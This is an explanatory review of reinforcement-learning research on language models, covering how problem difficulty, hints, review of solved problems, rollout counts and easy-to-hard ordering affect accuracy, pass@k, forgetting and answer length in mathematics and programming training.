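The team next trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH. To measure difficulty, they trained one copy on all 7,500 problems and gave it 64 attempts at each. They dropped the problems that this copy never solved and grouped the rest by pass rate, though the paper's text doesn't give the numerical cut-offs. They then trained new copies on the separate groups, with 16 rollouts per problem and no drift penalty. The table shows pass@128 after 512 steps.

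| Training data | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All problems | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |

The model trained only on hard problems scored 1.3 to 4.2 points higher on every test than the one trained on all problems. Its advantage over the model with no training is much less certain. It solved about seven more problems on OlympiadBench and one more on MATH500, but two or three fewer on Minerva Math, and each result comes from a single run.

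The team repeated part of the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On all three tests, hard-only training again beat training on all problems, scoring 57.8 against 50.4 on OlympiadBench. But it scored below the untrained model on OlympiadBench (57.8 against 61.0) and MATH500 (89.1 against 91.3). Hard-only training seems to have preserved more of what these models could already solve, but it isn't clear that it added much.

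Dropping the never-solved problems also makes hard data look better in these results. It probably removed many problems with wrong stored answers, as well as the kind of problem that did the most damage in the hard@8 experiments.

### How pass@k can rise while accuracy falls

Pass@128 rewards a small gain on a very hard problem and ignores a moderate loss on an easy one. Suppose a test has one of each:

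| | Easy problem, pass rate | Hard problem, pass rate | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 56% |
| After training | 80% | 2% | 41% | 96% |

Extending hard-only training from 512 to 2,048 steps lowered average accuracy on MATH500 and eventually lowered pass@k too. However, pass@128 kept rising on problems that the untrained model had never solved. The model was forgetting how to solve old problems faster than it was learning to solve new ones.

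The team attributes the loss to the model forgetting easy problems. That fits the fall in ordinary accuracy but explains the fall in pass@128 less convincingly. A problem whose pass rate drops from 90% to 1% still has a 72% chance of being solved at least once in 128 attempts, so the problems that disappeared from pass@128 were probably ones the untrained model had rarely solved.

Luck accounts for some of the gain on the never-solved problems, since a problem with a constant pass rate of 0.5% has a 47% chance of being solved at least once in the next 128 attempts. But luck would also have helped the model trained on all problems, which improved much less on the never-solved ones, so some of the gain from hard-only training is probably due to the training itself.

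### Whether the model stays near its starting point

According to the team, hard problems are slow to learn because reinforcement learning changes a model only slightly. Easy problems need only the internal features that the model already has, but hard problems need new ones, which take a long time to build. Building them also disturbs the old ones.

To measure how far training moves a model, the team examined four publicly released models trained with reinforcement learning and two trained with supervised fine-tuning. If the weights have hardly moved, a straight-line estimate should predict the trained model's outputs:

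estimated outputs = starting outputs + (slopes at the starting weights) × (change in weights)

The KL divergence between the real and estimated models was 0.04 to 0.13 for the four reinforcement-learning models, and 12.7 and 17.9 for the two supervised models. Internal activations also changed less under reinforcement learning. In the long hard-only run, the straight-line estimate became less accurate as the model forgot easier problems, which the explanation predicts.

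These measurements are good evidence that reinforcement learning made small changes to the released models, but they don't establish that this is why hard problems are slow to learn. The comparison didn't match the amount of training. A simpler possible cause is that hard problems seldom produce mixed groups, so the model gets few useful updates from them whatever its weights are.

### Which problems a model loses

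Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, followed individual problems through a single training run. They call a problem mastered when all its rollouts are correct, and measure

retention = (problems mastered at both steps) / (problems mastered at the earlier step)

GRPO gets no signal from a problem the model has mastered, but updates from other problems continue to change the weights. These updates can make the model worse at the mastered problem, and GRPO doesn't correct this until the model starts to fail the problem again. Qin and colleagues call the movement of problems in and out of the solved set "correct-set turnover".

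Researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which reads images as well as text, on 123,000 problems that a smaller model had failed in all four attempts. Validation accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising, eventually to about 190.

When mastered problems were rechecked during training, 21% of the checks included at least one wrong answer. This is weaker evidence of forgetting than it seems, because a model with a constant 97% pass rate on a problem would get at least one of eight attempts wrong 22% of the time. Giving the models 64 attempts at each of 700 validation problems before and after training is a better way to measure forgetting.

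| Pass rate before training | Problems | Average before | Average after GRPO | Share that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 240 | 0.0 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| Up to 10% | 137 | 4.7 | 44.3 | 24.1 |
| 10–30% | 100 | 18.7 | 63.0 | 20.0 |
| 30–50% | 55 | 40.3 | 69.9 | 21.8 |
| 50–70% | 43 | 59.1 | 83.5 | 16.3 |
| 70–90% | 38 | 80.6 | 85.9 | 21.1 |
| Over 90% | 87 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 12.6 |

The model's success rate on the easiest problems barely changed on average, even though the training set had been filtered for hard problems. The model was most likely to get worse at problems it had initially solved less than a tenth of the time, though some of those early successes would have been luck. The filter also selected problems that were hard for a smaller model. If the validation problems resemble the training problems, the 8B model could already solve about one in eight training problems almost every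 time, so its training set still contained easy problems.

### Reviewing solved problems

Qin and colleagues then tested whether reviewing mastered problems prevents the losses. Their method, ReMind, fills a tenth of every fifth batch with previously mastered problems, so these make up about 2% of all training problems. A problem leaves the review queue if the model solves it on every rollout and returns to it otherwise.

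With this review, the number of problems that the model had once solved but later got wrong fell from about 190 to 155, and its average on eight image-and-text tests rose from 60.3% to 64.1%. Three more ReMind runs all scored about 64.2%, but the team reports only one run of plain GRPO, so the size of the gain is less certain than these similar scores suggest.

Most of the gain didn't depend on choosing mastered problems. Reviewing a random selection of everything the model had seen gave 62.9%, and reviewing random mastered problems gave 62.4%. Timing did matter. The longer the team waited before reviewing a mastered problem, from 5 steps up to 40, the further retention fell behind that of problems reviewed immediately. A little review was enough, since raising its share to 10% lowered the average to 62.8%. (Some staged curricula apply the same idea by replaying earlier problems.)

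### The cost of too much easy practice

Easy problems can also reduce the range of problems a model solves. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for about 20 passes through MATH. Between the fifth pass and the last, average accuracy on OlympiadBench and Minerva Math rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the starting model had never solved became solvable, but a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable.

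Their explanation is that most updates come from problems the model can already solve. A problem with a pass rate of 1/8 already has a pass@256 of 1 − (7/8)^256, which is effectively 1. Further practice can make the model more reliable on that problem but can't raise its pass@256. The updates also shift the model toward the solutions it already produces most often, which makes it less likely to find unusual ones on other problems.

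One of their experiments comes close to measuring what easy problems contribute. They compared a run that trained on all problems with one that ignored any problem the current model solved in at least six of eight attempts. Both runs used a variant of RLVR that gives correct answers less weight.

| Test | Pass@1, all problems | Pass@1, easy ones ignored | Pass@256, all problems | Pass@256, easy ones ignored |
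|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 76.5 | 73.6 | 94.4 | 96.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.5 | 37.9 | 73.7 | 77.2 |
| Minerva Math | 38.9 | 35.0 | 77.9 | 80.8 |

Without the easy problems, pass@1 was lower and pass@256 was higher on all three tests. Two published results for the same baseline differ by up to a point, so the smaller gaps could be noise. If the model starts to forget a problem and its pass rate drops below six out of eight, this filter returns the problem to training, which a fixed hard set does not do.

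Chen and Zheng's team also trained only on problems that the current model had failed eight times out of eight, and on the harder tests pass@256 rose above the untrained model's. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, but their method gave each wrong answer a negative reward, which made the model less likely to repeat its mistakes. The model could also solve many of these problems with more attempts, since a problem with a pass@256 of 90% still has a 93% chance of eight failures in a row.

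Easy problems can also interfere with learning hard ones. In *POPE* (2026), adding an unrelated easy problem to training stalled learning on a hard one, while adding a closely related easy problem sped it up slightly.

### More rollouts help on hard data and hurt on easy data

The number of rollouts per problem changes these effects. In *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, Yu, Jang and Yu (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct 12 attempts at each MATH problem. They called problems with 1 to 4 correct attempts hard, 5 to 8 medium and 9 to 11 easy. They then did nine training runs, each on 1,400 problems from one group with 4, 8 or 16 rollouts per problem.

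More rollouts slightly raised average accuracy on MATH500 and two years of AIME, whatever the difficulty of the training problems. Pass@256, however, fell with more rollouts on easy data, rose on hard data and peaked at eight rollouts on medium data.

Yu and colleagues attribute this to how evenly success is spread across the test problems. If a model solves each of two problems half the time, its average accuracy is 50% and its average pass@8 is 99.6%. If it instead always solves one and never solves the other, its accuracy is unchanged but its pass@8 falls to 50%. They suggest that extra rollouts on easy data push the model towards the second case by perfecting familiar methods that fail on harder problems. The arithmetic is correct, but it describes the pattern without explaining why easy data should produce it.

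The loss of pass@256 on easy data could instead be another case of training for too long. Every run made five passes through its data with 256 rollouts per update, so the runs with more rollouts per problem also updated the weights more times. Runs with 16 rollouts per problem made about 438 updates of 16 problems each, four times as many as runs with 4 rollouts, which made about 109 updates of 64 problems each. The three-test average is also sensitive to single questions, since one AIME problem moves it by 1.1 points.

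### Why failure can make answers longer

Training without easy problems may also make answers longer. Wrong answers tend to be much longer than correct ones. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) found that a 1.5B reasoning model averaged 3,518 tokens on correct MATH500 answers and 11,519 on wrong ones. Some of this gap arises because hard problems both require longer reasoning and cause more errors. But *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that even among attempts at the same question, shorter ones were more often correct.

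Fatemi and colleagues argue that training on failures encourages length. For PPO, they show that the average loss on an answer is roughly proportional to

−R / (T × (1 − λ))

R is the final reward minus the reward that PPO's second network predicted, T is the number of tokens, and λ, usually 0.95, controls how far back the final reward affects earlier tokens. If R is −0.5 and λ is 0.95, a 1,000-token answer has a loss of 0.01 and a 10,000-token answer has a loss of 0.001. The optimizer can therefore reduce the loss by making wrong answers longer. When the team trained the 1.5B model with PPO on four Olympiad problems it never solved, its answers grew longer as the loss fell.

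GRPO behaves differently on problems the model never solves, because all the advantages are zero. When Fatemi and colleagues used it to train on four such Olympiad problems, the drift penalty dominated the updates and some answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Under GRPO, the pressure towards longer answers has to come from problems the model occasionally solves. Most rollouts on these problems are wrong, and their negative advantage makes every token in them less likely, including the one that ends the answer.

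Training only on hard problems doesn't always make answers longer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* links longer answers after hard training to filler phrases, but the model rewarded for answering with just "40" began giving shorter answers.

### Moderately easy problems and shorter answers

Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, used easy problems to keep answers short without penalizing length. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which reasons at length before answering, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. They removed only the problems the model solved on all 16 attempts from their mathematics data, leaving a set weighted towards moderately easy ones. A second stage used 14,500 harder problems.

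The proposed explanation is that easy problems have short solutions, which fit within the token limit and are regularly rewarded, while long attempts at hard problems often run out of tokens and receive no reward. Training therefore reinforces mostly concise text, and this concision carries over to harder problems.

The next table gives results with a 42,000-token limit at test time. The averages cover six tests, including Omni-MATH-Hard, a set of 100 Olympiad problems.

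| Model | Average tokens | AIME 2025 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | Average accuracy | Average without Omni-MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11,491 | 21,090 | 73.3 | 61.7 | 73.1 |
| After the easier stage | 6,270 | 10,604 | 60.0 | 63.9 | 69.6 |
| After the harder stage | 5,712 | 9,368 | 70.0 | 68.5 | 72.8 |

Both stages together halved the length of the answers with almost no loss of accuracy on the five tests other than Omni-MATH-Hard. The easier stage alone lowered the AIME score by four questions out of 30. Average accuracy rose only because of gains on Omni-MATH-Hard, where the starting model scored 4.6%. A 3B model that was far weaker on AIME scored 35.3% on Omni-MATH-Hard, so the starting model probably scored low more because it left answers unfinished than because it was poor at mathematics.

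The easy problems may not have caused the shortening. Bounhar and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on hard problems alone, and their token limit favours shorter answers at any difficulty. The limit cut off more than 15% of the model's answers at the start of training.

Fatemi and colleagues also got shorter answers from problems that weren't especially easy. They trained reasoning models on sets of four AIME problems with average pass rates of 38%, 25% and 16%, and answers became shorter in every case as accuracy on the training problems rose. Training on eight of MATH's level 5 problems cut the 1.5B model's average answer length from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, but also lowered its scores on three mathematics tests by 1 to 3 points. Solving the training problems occasionally may therefore be enough to keep a model's answers short.

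Answer length matters most when the token limit is tight. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 scored 73.3% on AIME 2025 with a limit of 42,000 tokens but about 33% with a limit of 16,000. By the end of the easier stage, it scored about 70% with the 16,000-token limit. Much of that gain probably came from finishing answers that the limit would previously have cut off.

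## Hard problems that models fail to learn, and ways to make them learnable

Under GRPO, a model can learn from a hard problem only if it sometimes solves the problem, but occasional success isn't always enough. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) reports many problems that models occasionally solved and were rewarded for during training but didn't learn to solve reliably. Other teams made problems with pass rates near zero useful for training by supplying part of the solution, giving partial credit, or training on a broader set of problems first.

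### Rewarded but not learned

Chen and her co-authors called a problem hard if the model's pass rate on it was below 10% before training. They called a hard problem unlearnable if the model produced at least one correct rollout during training but its pass rate, measured from 32 attempts, was still below 10% once validation accuracy had levelled off. They trained each model three times and kept only the problems that were in the same group every time. The table shows percentages of the hard problems.

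| Model | Training problems | Unlearnable | Learned | No correct rollout in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MATH levels 1–4 | 30.2 | 25.6 | 23.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH levels 3–5 | 21.9 | 31.6 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | DeepScaleR | 16.7 | 14.2 | 47.2 |

Setting aside the last column, the models failed to learn about as many hard problems as they learned.

"Unlearnable" here means only that a model hasn't learned a problem by the point where a developer would normally stop training. A problem whose pass rate rose from 1% to 9% would still count as unlearnable, even though the model had improved a lot on it. In longer runs, the reward on some of these problems eventually jumped, but validation accuracy fell at the same time.

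### Fixes that failed

A shortage of correct rollouts does not seem to explain why some problems are unlearnable. To test this, the team sampled 32 rollouts per problem and trained on eight of them, always one correct and seven wrong, reusing an earlier correct rollout when the new sample had none. This slowed progress on the learnable problems and didn't help with the unlearnable ones. Training on the unlearnable problems alone, with groups of 64, didn't help either. The team also fine-tuned the 0.5B model on 800 correct solutions written by a 7B model, 200 of them to unlearnable problems. Pass rates barely changed on the unlearnable problems, though they rose on the others.

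Clipping and the drift penalty do not seem to suppress the updates, since loosening the clipping rule or removing the penalty made no difference. Both limit how far a model can shift toward text to which it assigns low probability, but the correct rollouts on unlearnable problems were about as probable as those on other problems. Clipping also affected every group about equally.

The team also tested whether wrong rollouts cancel out the correct ones by comparing their gradients, the directions in which training on each rollout would push the weights. On unlearnable problems, the gradients of correct and wrong rollouts stayed closely aligned throughout training, while on learnable problems they came to point in opposite directions. The team concludes that cancellation doesn't cause the failure to learn. This follows only if the gradients already include the sign of the advantage. If they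 don't, the aligned gradients would cancel once the wrong rollouts received negative advantages, and the result would support cancellation as the cause.

### Gradients unlike those of other problems

The paper's own explanation comes from comparing the gradients of different problems. For 100 problems in each group, the team drew 1,000 rollouts from the untrained 0.5B model, averaged the gradients of the correct ones, and measured the cosine similarity between every pair of problems. Easy problems had similar gradients, with cosines above 0.7. Unlearnable problems had low similarity to every other problem, including other unlearnable ones. Training on other problems would therefore do little to help the model solve them, since it moves the weights in unrelated directions.

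Noise could account for some of this gap. Each average uses only the correct rollouts out of 1,000, and unlearnable problems probably had fewer of them. Suppose the random part of one rollout's gradient is three times as long as the part shared by all correct rollouts on that problem. Averaging 300 rollouts removes nearly all the noise, but averaging three leaves enough to halve the measured cosine similarity with any other problem's gradient. Using the same number of correct rollouts in each average would show how much of the gap is real.

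GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning in correct-answer rollouts from 0 to 5. It also gave lower marks on unlearnable problems than on learnable ones, and the gap widened as training went on. Some of these answers are right by luck, and rewarding them gives the model nothing it can use again. In one example, a model asked for the volume of a three-dimensional region treats the region as a square with an area of 256, multiplies by an unexplained 1/8 and gets 32, which happens to be right.

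### Why easier practice didn't help

A model that lacks the skills for a problem might learn them by practicing on related problems. For each unlearnable problem, the team had GPT-5 write five similar problems and break the original into subproblems. They then trained the model on the original and new problems together. The model learned the subproblems even faster than the ordinary learnable problems, but its reward on the originals barely rose. The slight improvement after 60 steps was probably memorization, because pass@16 on the validation set had been falling since step 20.

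Even near-copies of a problem had different gradients. One problem is to find the positive integer x that satisfies x(x+1)(x+2)(x+3) + 1 = 379². Its variants mostly changed only the numbers and letters, yet the cosine similarity between their gradients and the original's was 0.30.

Training on learnable problems first also failed. The team left the unlearnable problems out until training converged, then added them along with an equal number of problems from the first stage. By then the model was much better at mathematics in general, but its pass rate on the unlearnable problems rose no faster than in ordinary training, and its reasoning on them was no better. Validation accuracy also dropped once the second stage began. This fits the gradient result, since the skills learned in the first stage didn't carry over.

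Chen and colleagues suspect that hard problems can be made learnable by changing the training that comes before reinforcement learning. Two versions of Llama-3.2-3B that another group had trained on 20 billion more tokens showed higher gradient similarity on hard problems, but the team didn't test whether those versions learn more of them. All the experiments used mathematics and models of at most 3 billion parameters, and none measured effects on other subjects.

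### Putting part of the solution in the question

In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave the model hints while it worked on the original problem, which the unlearnability study never did. They first compared easy and hard problems without hints, using Nemotron-1.5B, a small reasoning model from NVIDIA. They started with 26,000 mathematics problems that another 1.5B model had solved at most once in eight attempts, and formed an easy set and a hard set of about 4,000 problems each. Nemotron solved each easy problem seven or eight times in eight attempts, and each hard problem at most once.

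After 1,000 GRPO steps on the easy set, pass@k at large k was lower than before training. Training on the hard set raised pass@k, but much more slowly because rewards were rare. Hints were meant to speed up learning on hard problems while keeping their benefit.

A hint is the opening portion of a written solution, placed after the question. For example, one problem gives an equation that an unknown function f satisfies for every positive integer, and asks for all possible values of f(1000). The hint includes the facts that applying f twice returns the original number, that f leaves odd numbers unchanged, and that it either leaves even numbers unchanged or swaps them in pairs. The model then has little left to do except conclude that f(1000) can be any even number.

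The next table shows how Nemotron did on the 26,000 problems, with eight attempts at each.

| Share of solution shown | Never solved | Sometimes solved | Always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,812 | 15,838 | 6,391 |
| 25% | 3,155 | 15,727 | 7,159 |
| 50% | 143 | 8,157 | 17,741 |

A hint that contains half of the solution often gives away the answer, while one that contains a quarter barely helps. The team trained for 100 steps with 50% hints and then for 1,900 steps with 25% hints, keeping only problems that the model solved in at most four of eight attempts with the hint. The tests included no hints, and the averages below cover five mathematics competitions and benchmarks.

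| Training | Steps | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.1 |
| Same problems, no hints | 2,000 | 60.4 |
| 50% hints throughout | 2,000 | 60.3 |
| 50% hints, then 25% | 1,100 | 61.0 |
| 50% hints, then 25% | 2,000 | 63.3 |

About 70% of the gain came without any hints. Adding hints raised the result by nearly 3 points, improved scores on all five tests, and matched the no-hint result in roughly half the training steps. But giving generous hints throughout training did no better than giving none, so reducing them mattered. Each figure comes from one training run.

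Li and colleagues explain the faster learning with a simple calculation. If a solution has two steps and the model gets each right 1% of the time, it needs about 10,000 attempts to solve the problem, but only about 100 if the hint supplies the first step. This explains how the model earns rewards with the hint, but not why it later manages the first step alone. *POPE*, which trains on each hard problem both with and without a hint, attributes this transfer partly to backtracking. When a model revisits and reworks the hint's steps, it practises some of the reasoning it will need without the hint.

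The choice of hint also matters. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) describes a problem where a hint giving the first half of the solution covers only routine steps, so the model still fails at the step that had blocked it. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints whenever every rollout fails, and derives a guarantee of transfer that is stronger when correct solutions depend less on the hint. In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025), the model writes its own general hints from the question and the stored answer, so no written solution is needed. Baidu used partial solutions on hard problems to train a large commercial model, and revealed less of them as training progressed (*ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report*, 2026).

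QuestA includes a small check outside mathematics, using a different 1.5B model. After 750 steps with 50% hints, the model's mathematics score rose from 36.3% to 42.8%. Its average on five tests of science, logic and programming rose from 18.0% to 18.8%, and each test improved by 0.1 to 1.3 points. The gains outside mathematics are too small to establish a benefit, but they show no sign of the damage seen in some runs trained only on hard problems.

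### Hard problems as a second stage

Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested hints on a model already trained with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 40,000 problems, then collected the 6,500 that it failed in all 20 attempts. An AI agent and human reviewers removed those with flawed solutions, leaving 5,700. In a second stage, they trained the model on these hard problems alone, a mixture of easy and hard problems, or the hard problems with hints. To create the hints, they split each solution into four parts and made several versions of the problem, showing from none to all four of the parts.

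| Test | After stage 1 | Hard only | Mixed | Hard with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 46.7 | 41.7 | 40.0 | 50.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 67.5 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 71.3 |
| MATH500 | 80.0 | 80.5 | 80.8 | 81.0 |
| GSM8K | 91.8 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 39.1 | 37.4 | 38.9 | 40.1 |
| Average | 65.0 | 63.6 | 63.1 | 67.0 |

Only training with hints raised the overall score above that of the first stage. The differences come mainly from AIME and AMC, which have few questions. On the other three tests, training with hints scored an average of 0.9 points above the first stage, while hard-only training scored 0.2 below it. The hinted set also contained several versions of each problem, so it had more variety and probably more mixed groups. Hard-only training didn't lower scores on the easy GSM8K questions, but all the tests were in mathematics.

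These results don't refute the unlearnability study, because higher average scores don't show whether the model learned the particular problems that ordinary training fails to teach. QuestA comes closer to showing this, since after training its model solved more of the training problems without hints, including many it had previously solved at most once in eight attempts. A direct test would require identifying unlearnable problems by Chen's definition, training a model on them with hints, and measuring its pass rates on them without hints.

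### Partial credit and sudden success

Programming offers another form of help, because a program can pass some of its tests even when it fails others. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used puzzles based on an old Flash game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured marks on their tapes. They invented a new programming language for these puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions. In one family of 742 training puzzles, the program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 solved none of them in 128 attempts.

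The model learned nothing when it was rewarded only for passing every test. When the team instead rewarded the share of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 1% of its programs fully correct. The team then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. Success stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%, including on new puzzles from the same family. The team calls this grokking, a term for sudden mastery after a long plateau. The plateau alone took about 350,000 rollouts, at 768 per step, and many developers would have given up before it ended.

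Even with partial credit, the model never wrote a fully correct program for a harder family of problems, though the share of tests passed rose a little. Practice on some other puzzles could replace partial credit. After an introductory stage, practice on matching colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of the target family, but practice on similarly difficult puzzles that treat colours as binary digits did not.

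Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested two methods that reward individual steps, and both failed completely. The task was to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one of its ten arms, which their 1.5B model never managed at first. Both methods score a step by how often continuations from it succeed, so when none succeed, every step scores zero. The result therefore doesn't rule out denser rewards that a model can earn without full success, such as a reward for passing some of a program's tests.

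Adding networks with five arms of five points each allowed the same model to solve the large networks. Adding networks with only two arms didn't, because the model learned to try two routes and then commit to an answer. But in *POPE*, mixing 256 easier mathematics problems with 256 hard ones made performance rise quickly at first and then level off lower than it did with training on the hard ones alone. The small networks require the same search procedure as the large ones, whereas any given easier mathematics problem may share little with a hard one.

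Sun and colleagues tested transfer only within programming. After training on simple simulations of bouncing balls, their model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined features it had practised separately. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

### A harder second stage in competitive programming

*DRIVE*, from Tencent's Hunyuan team, prepares the model by training it on a broad set of problems, then uses many more rollouts per problem on the hardest ones. It gives the model no hints or partial solutions. In the first stage, the team trained a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B on 9,000 programming problems for 32 steps, with eight rollouts per problem. The second stage used the 175 problems in LiveCodeBench V6, starting with the 72 hardest and narrowing to 50 and then 25, with at least 64 rollouts per problem.

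| Training | LiveCode 08–11 | LiveCode V5 | LeetCode | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.2 | 59.4 | 57.8 | 11.5 |
| First stage only | 62.5 | 62.7 | 60.3 | 11.2 |
| Second stage only | 63.6 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 14.2 |
| The 9,000 problems, longer token limit | 67.6 | 68.8 | 59.2 | 10.2 |
| All 175 V6 problems, one stage | 50.6 | 51.2 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| Both stages | 69.9 | 69.7 | 65.3 | 18.2 |
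| Both stages, 109 more hard problems | 71.2 | 70.7 | 67.8 | 18.8 |

The harder second stage improved every benchmark in the table, which omits V6 because the model trained on it. But the second stage also raised the token limit from 24,000 to 32,000. Training on the broad set with the longer limit achieved most of the gain on the two LiveCodeBench tests, so that gain can't all be due to the hard problems. The evidence that hard problems help comes mainly from LeetCode and Codeforces, where the lead over the broad run was about two problems out of 32 and between two and three out of 33, respectively.

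A larger internal model showed a similar pattern. The first stage lowered its LeetCode score from 62.7% to 61.1% and its Codeforces score from 15.5% to 12.3%, and the second stage raised them to 72.2% and 19.4%. The team tested only programming, so a loss in mathematics, science or other subjects would not appear in these results.

*DRIVE* also describes a problem that resisted ordinary training. When the team trained on four problems with eight rollouts each, the pass rates on two rose from about 16% and 22% to around 80% within 60 steps. Another went from 12% to 37%, and the last stayed at 12.5%. At that pass rate, about two thirds of the groups contain both correct and wrong rollouts, so the model had plenty of signal. When training used a single problem, more rollouts sped up learning, unlike in Chen's experiments with a far smaller model.

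### When to discard a problem and when to help

Before discarding a problem with a zero pass rate, a developer should check the stored answer and retest the problem with more attempts and a higher token limit. *Beyond Accuracy* removed about an eighth of its unsolved problems because their solutions were flawed.

If a problem passes those checks, it is worth trying to help the model when a written solution, partial credit or a closely related easier task is available. If none is, setting aside a problem the model never solves loses little. A developer can test a hint before training by checking whether the model gets some rollouts right and others wrong with it. Problems like the 143 that Nemotron never solved even when given half the solution are good candidates for removal.

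Problems with a tiny but positive pass rate need more caution, because GRPO will reinforce whatever produced the rare success. If the reasoning in the correct rollouts is sound, larger groups make sense. If it is flawed, more rollouts will mostly reward the same flawed reasoning, and the developer should add a hint or drop the problem. If a problem's pass rate stays flat while others improve, that is a reason to read its rollouts. A late jump in reward that coincides with falling validation accuracy is a reason to stop training.

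## Easy-to-hard ordering, mixing and replay

A curriculum sets which difficulties a model trains on at each stage. Moving from easy to hard might let a model benefit from hard problems once it is ready for them. But it also ends with training on only hard problems, which made some models forget easier skills. Sorting problems from easy to hard did no better than shuffling them in the two most controlled tests, and did clearly worse in one of them. Schedules that adjust to the model's current results look more promising, though their measured gains in final accuracy are small.

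### How a shuffled mixture orders itself

Shuffling may work well because a mixture of difficulties already acts as a curriculum. The model first earns rewards mostly on the easier problems, and learning those lets it solve slightly harder ones and earn rewards on them too. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, call this an implicit curriculum. They trained a model to multiply two N-digit numbers, mixing several values of N. When the values were closely spaced, the model progressed steadily from short numbers to long ones. When they were far apart, accuracy on the longer problems stayed flat for long periods before jumping, and sometimes it never rose.

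The team also proved a version of this result for a very simple network that must apply L changes to a starting state in the right order and report the final state. The network can already carry out any single change, so it only has to learn which change comes next. If it trains only on long problems, it does no better than guessing among the d possible states, and the useful part of each update shrinks exponentially as L grows.

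In the mixed training set, each problem length is R times the one before. Let C be the longest problem the network can learn without help from shorter ones. After it masters one length (99% correct), the number of updates before it gets 1% of the next length right grows roughly as follows:

- **Gaps that widen without limit:** d^(C − 1)
- **Gaps of a fixed size R:** at most d^(C − 1 − C²/(C + R))

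With d = 60 and C = 4, the second expression is about 55,000 times smaller than the first when R = 2, but only about 235 times smaller when R = 8. (These figures only illustrate the formula, because the theorem concerns very large d and leaves out constants.)

A rough calculation shows why gaps in difficulty matter. Suppose a model solves half of all 10-step problems and is equally reliable at every step. It would solve 25% of 20-step problems but only about 0.1% of 100-step problems. While still learning the 10-step problems, it would earn regular rewards on the 20-step ones and almost none on the 100-step ones.

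The proof leaves out two of the main ways hard problems do harm. Every length requires the same skill, so practice on long problems doesn't interfere with solving short ones. The proof also assumes that applying the changes in a wrong order almost never gives the right final state, but real verifiers often reward flawed reasoning. The theory gives a reason to fill gaps in the range of difficulty but doesn't establish that mixing protects a model's other abilities.

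### Sorted problems against shuffled ones

In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) compared several orders of training problems, using the same number of updates for each. They generated three kinds of problem: chains of arithmetic steps, totals of many parts, and puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. They tested the models on problems harder than any in the training set. The table shows accuracy on the hardest arithmetic problems after GRPO training on chains of 1 to 5 steps and totals of 2 to 10 parts.

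| Test problems | Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of 11–18 steps | Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | 27 | 28 |
| Chains of 11–18 steps | Llama-3.2-3B | 44 | 87 | 87 |
| Chains of 11–18 steps | Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Chains of 11–18 steps | Qwen3-1.7B | 69 | 75 | 76 |
| Totals of 16–19 parts | Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 53 | 52 |
| Totals of 16–19 parts | Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 87 | 85 |
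| Totals of 16–19 parts | Qwen3-0.6B | 51 | 59 | 58 |

Training raised these scores by up to 77 points, while the order changed them by at most 2. Hard-to-easy and mixed-range schedules gave similar results, and so did supervised fine-tuning.

Random order worked even when the model could initially solve few of the harder training problems. Before training, Llama-3.2-1B solved 59% of totals with up to six parts but only 4% of those with ten. After training in either random or easy-to-hard order, it solved 94% of the ten-part problems. The implicit curriculum predicts this result for a training set without large gaps.

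The easy-to-hard runs also showed no forgetting. The models trained on one level at a time and finished on the hardest, yet all four in the table scored exactly the same on one-step chains as they did after training in random order. This is probably because longer chains keep exercising the skills that short ones need. Mordig and colleagues measured final accuracy, not how quickly the models learned, so a curriculum might still have reached the same scores sooner.

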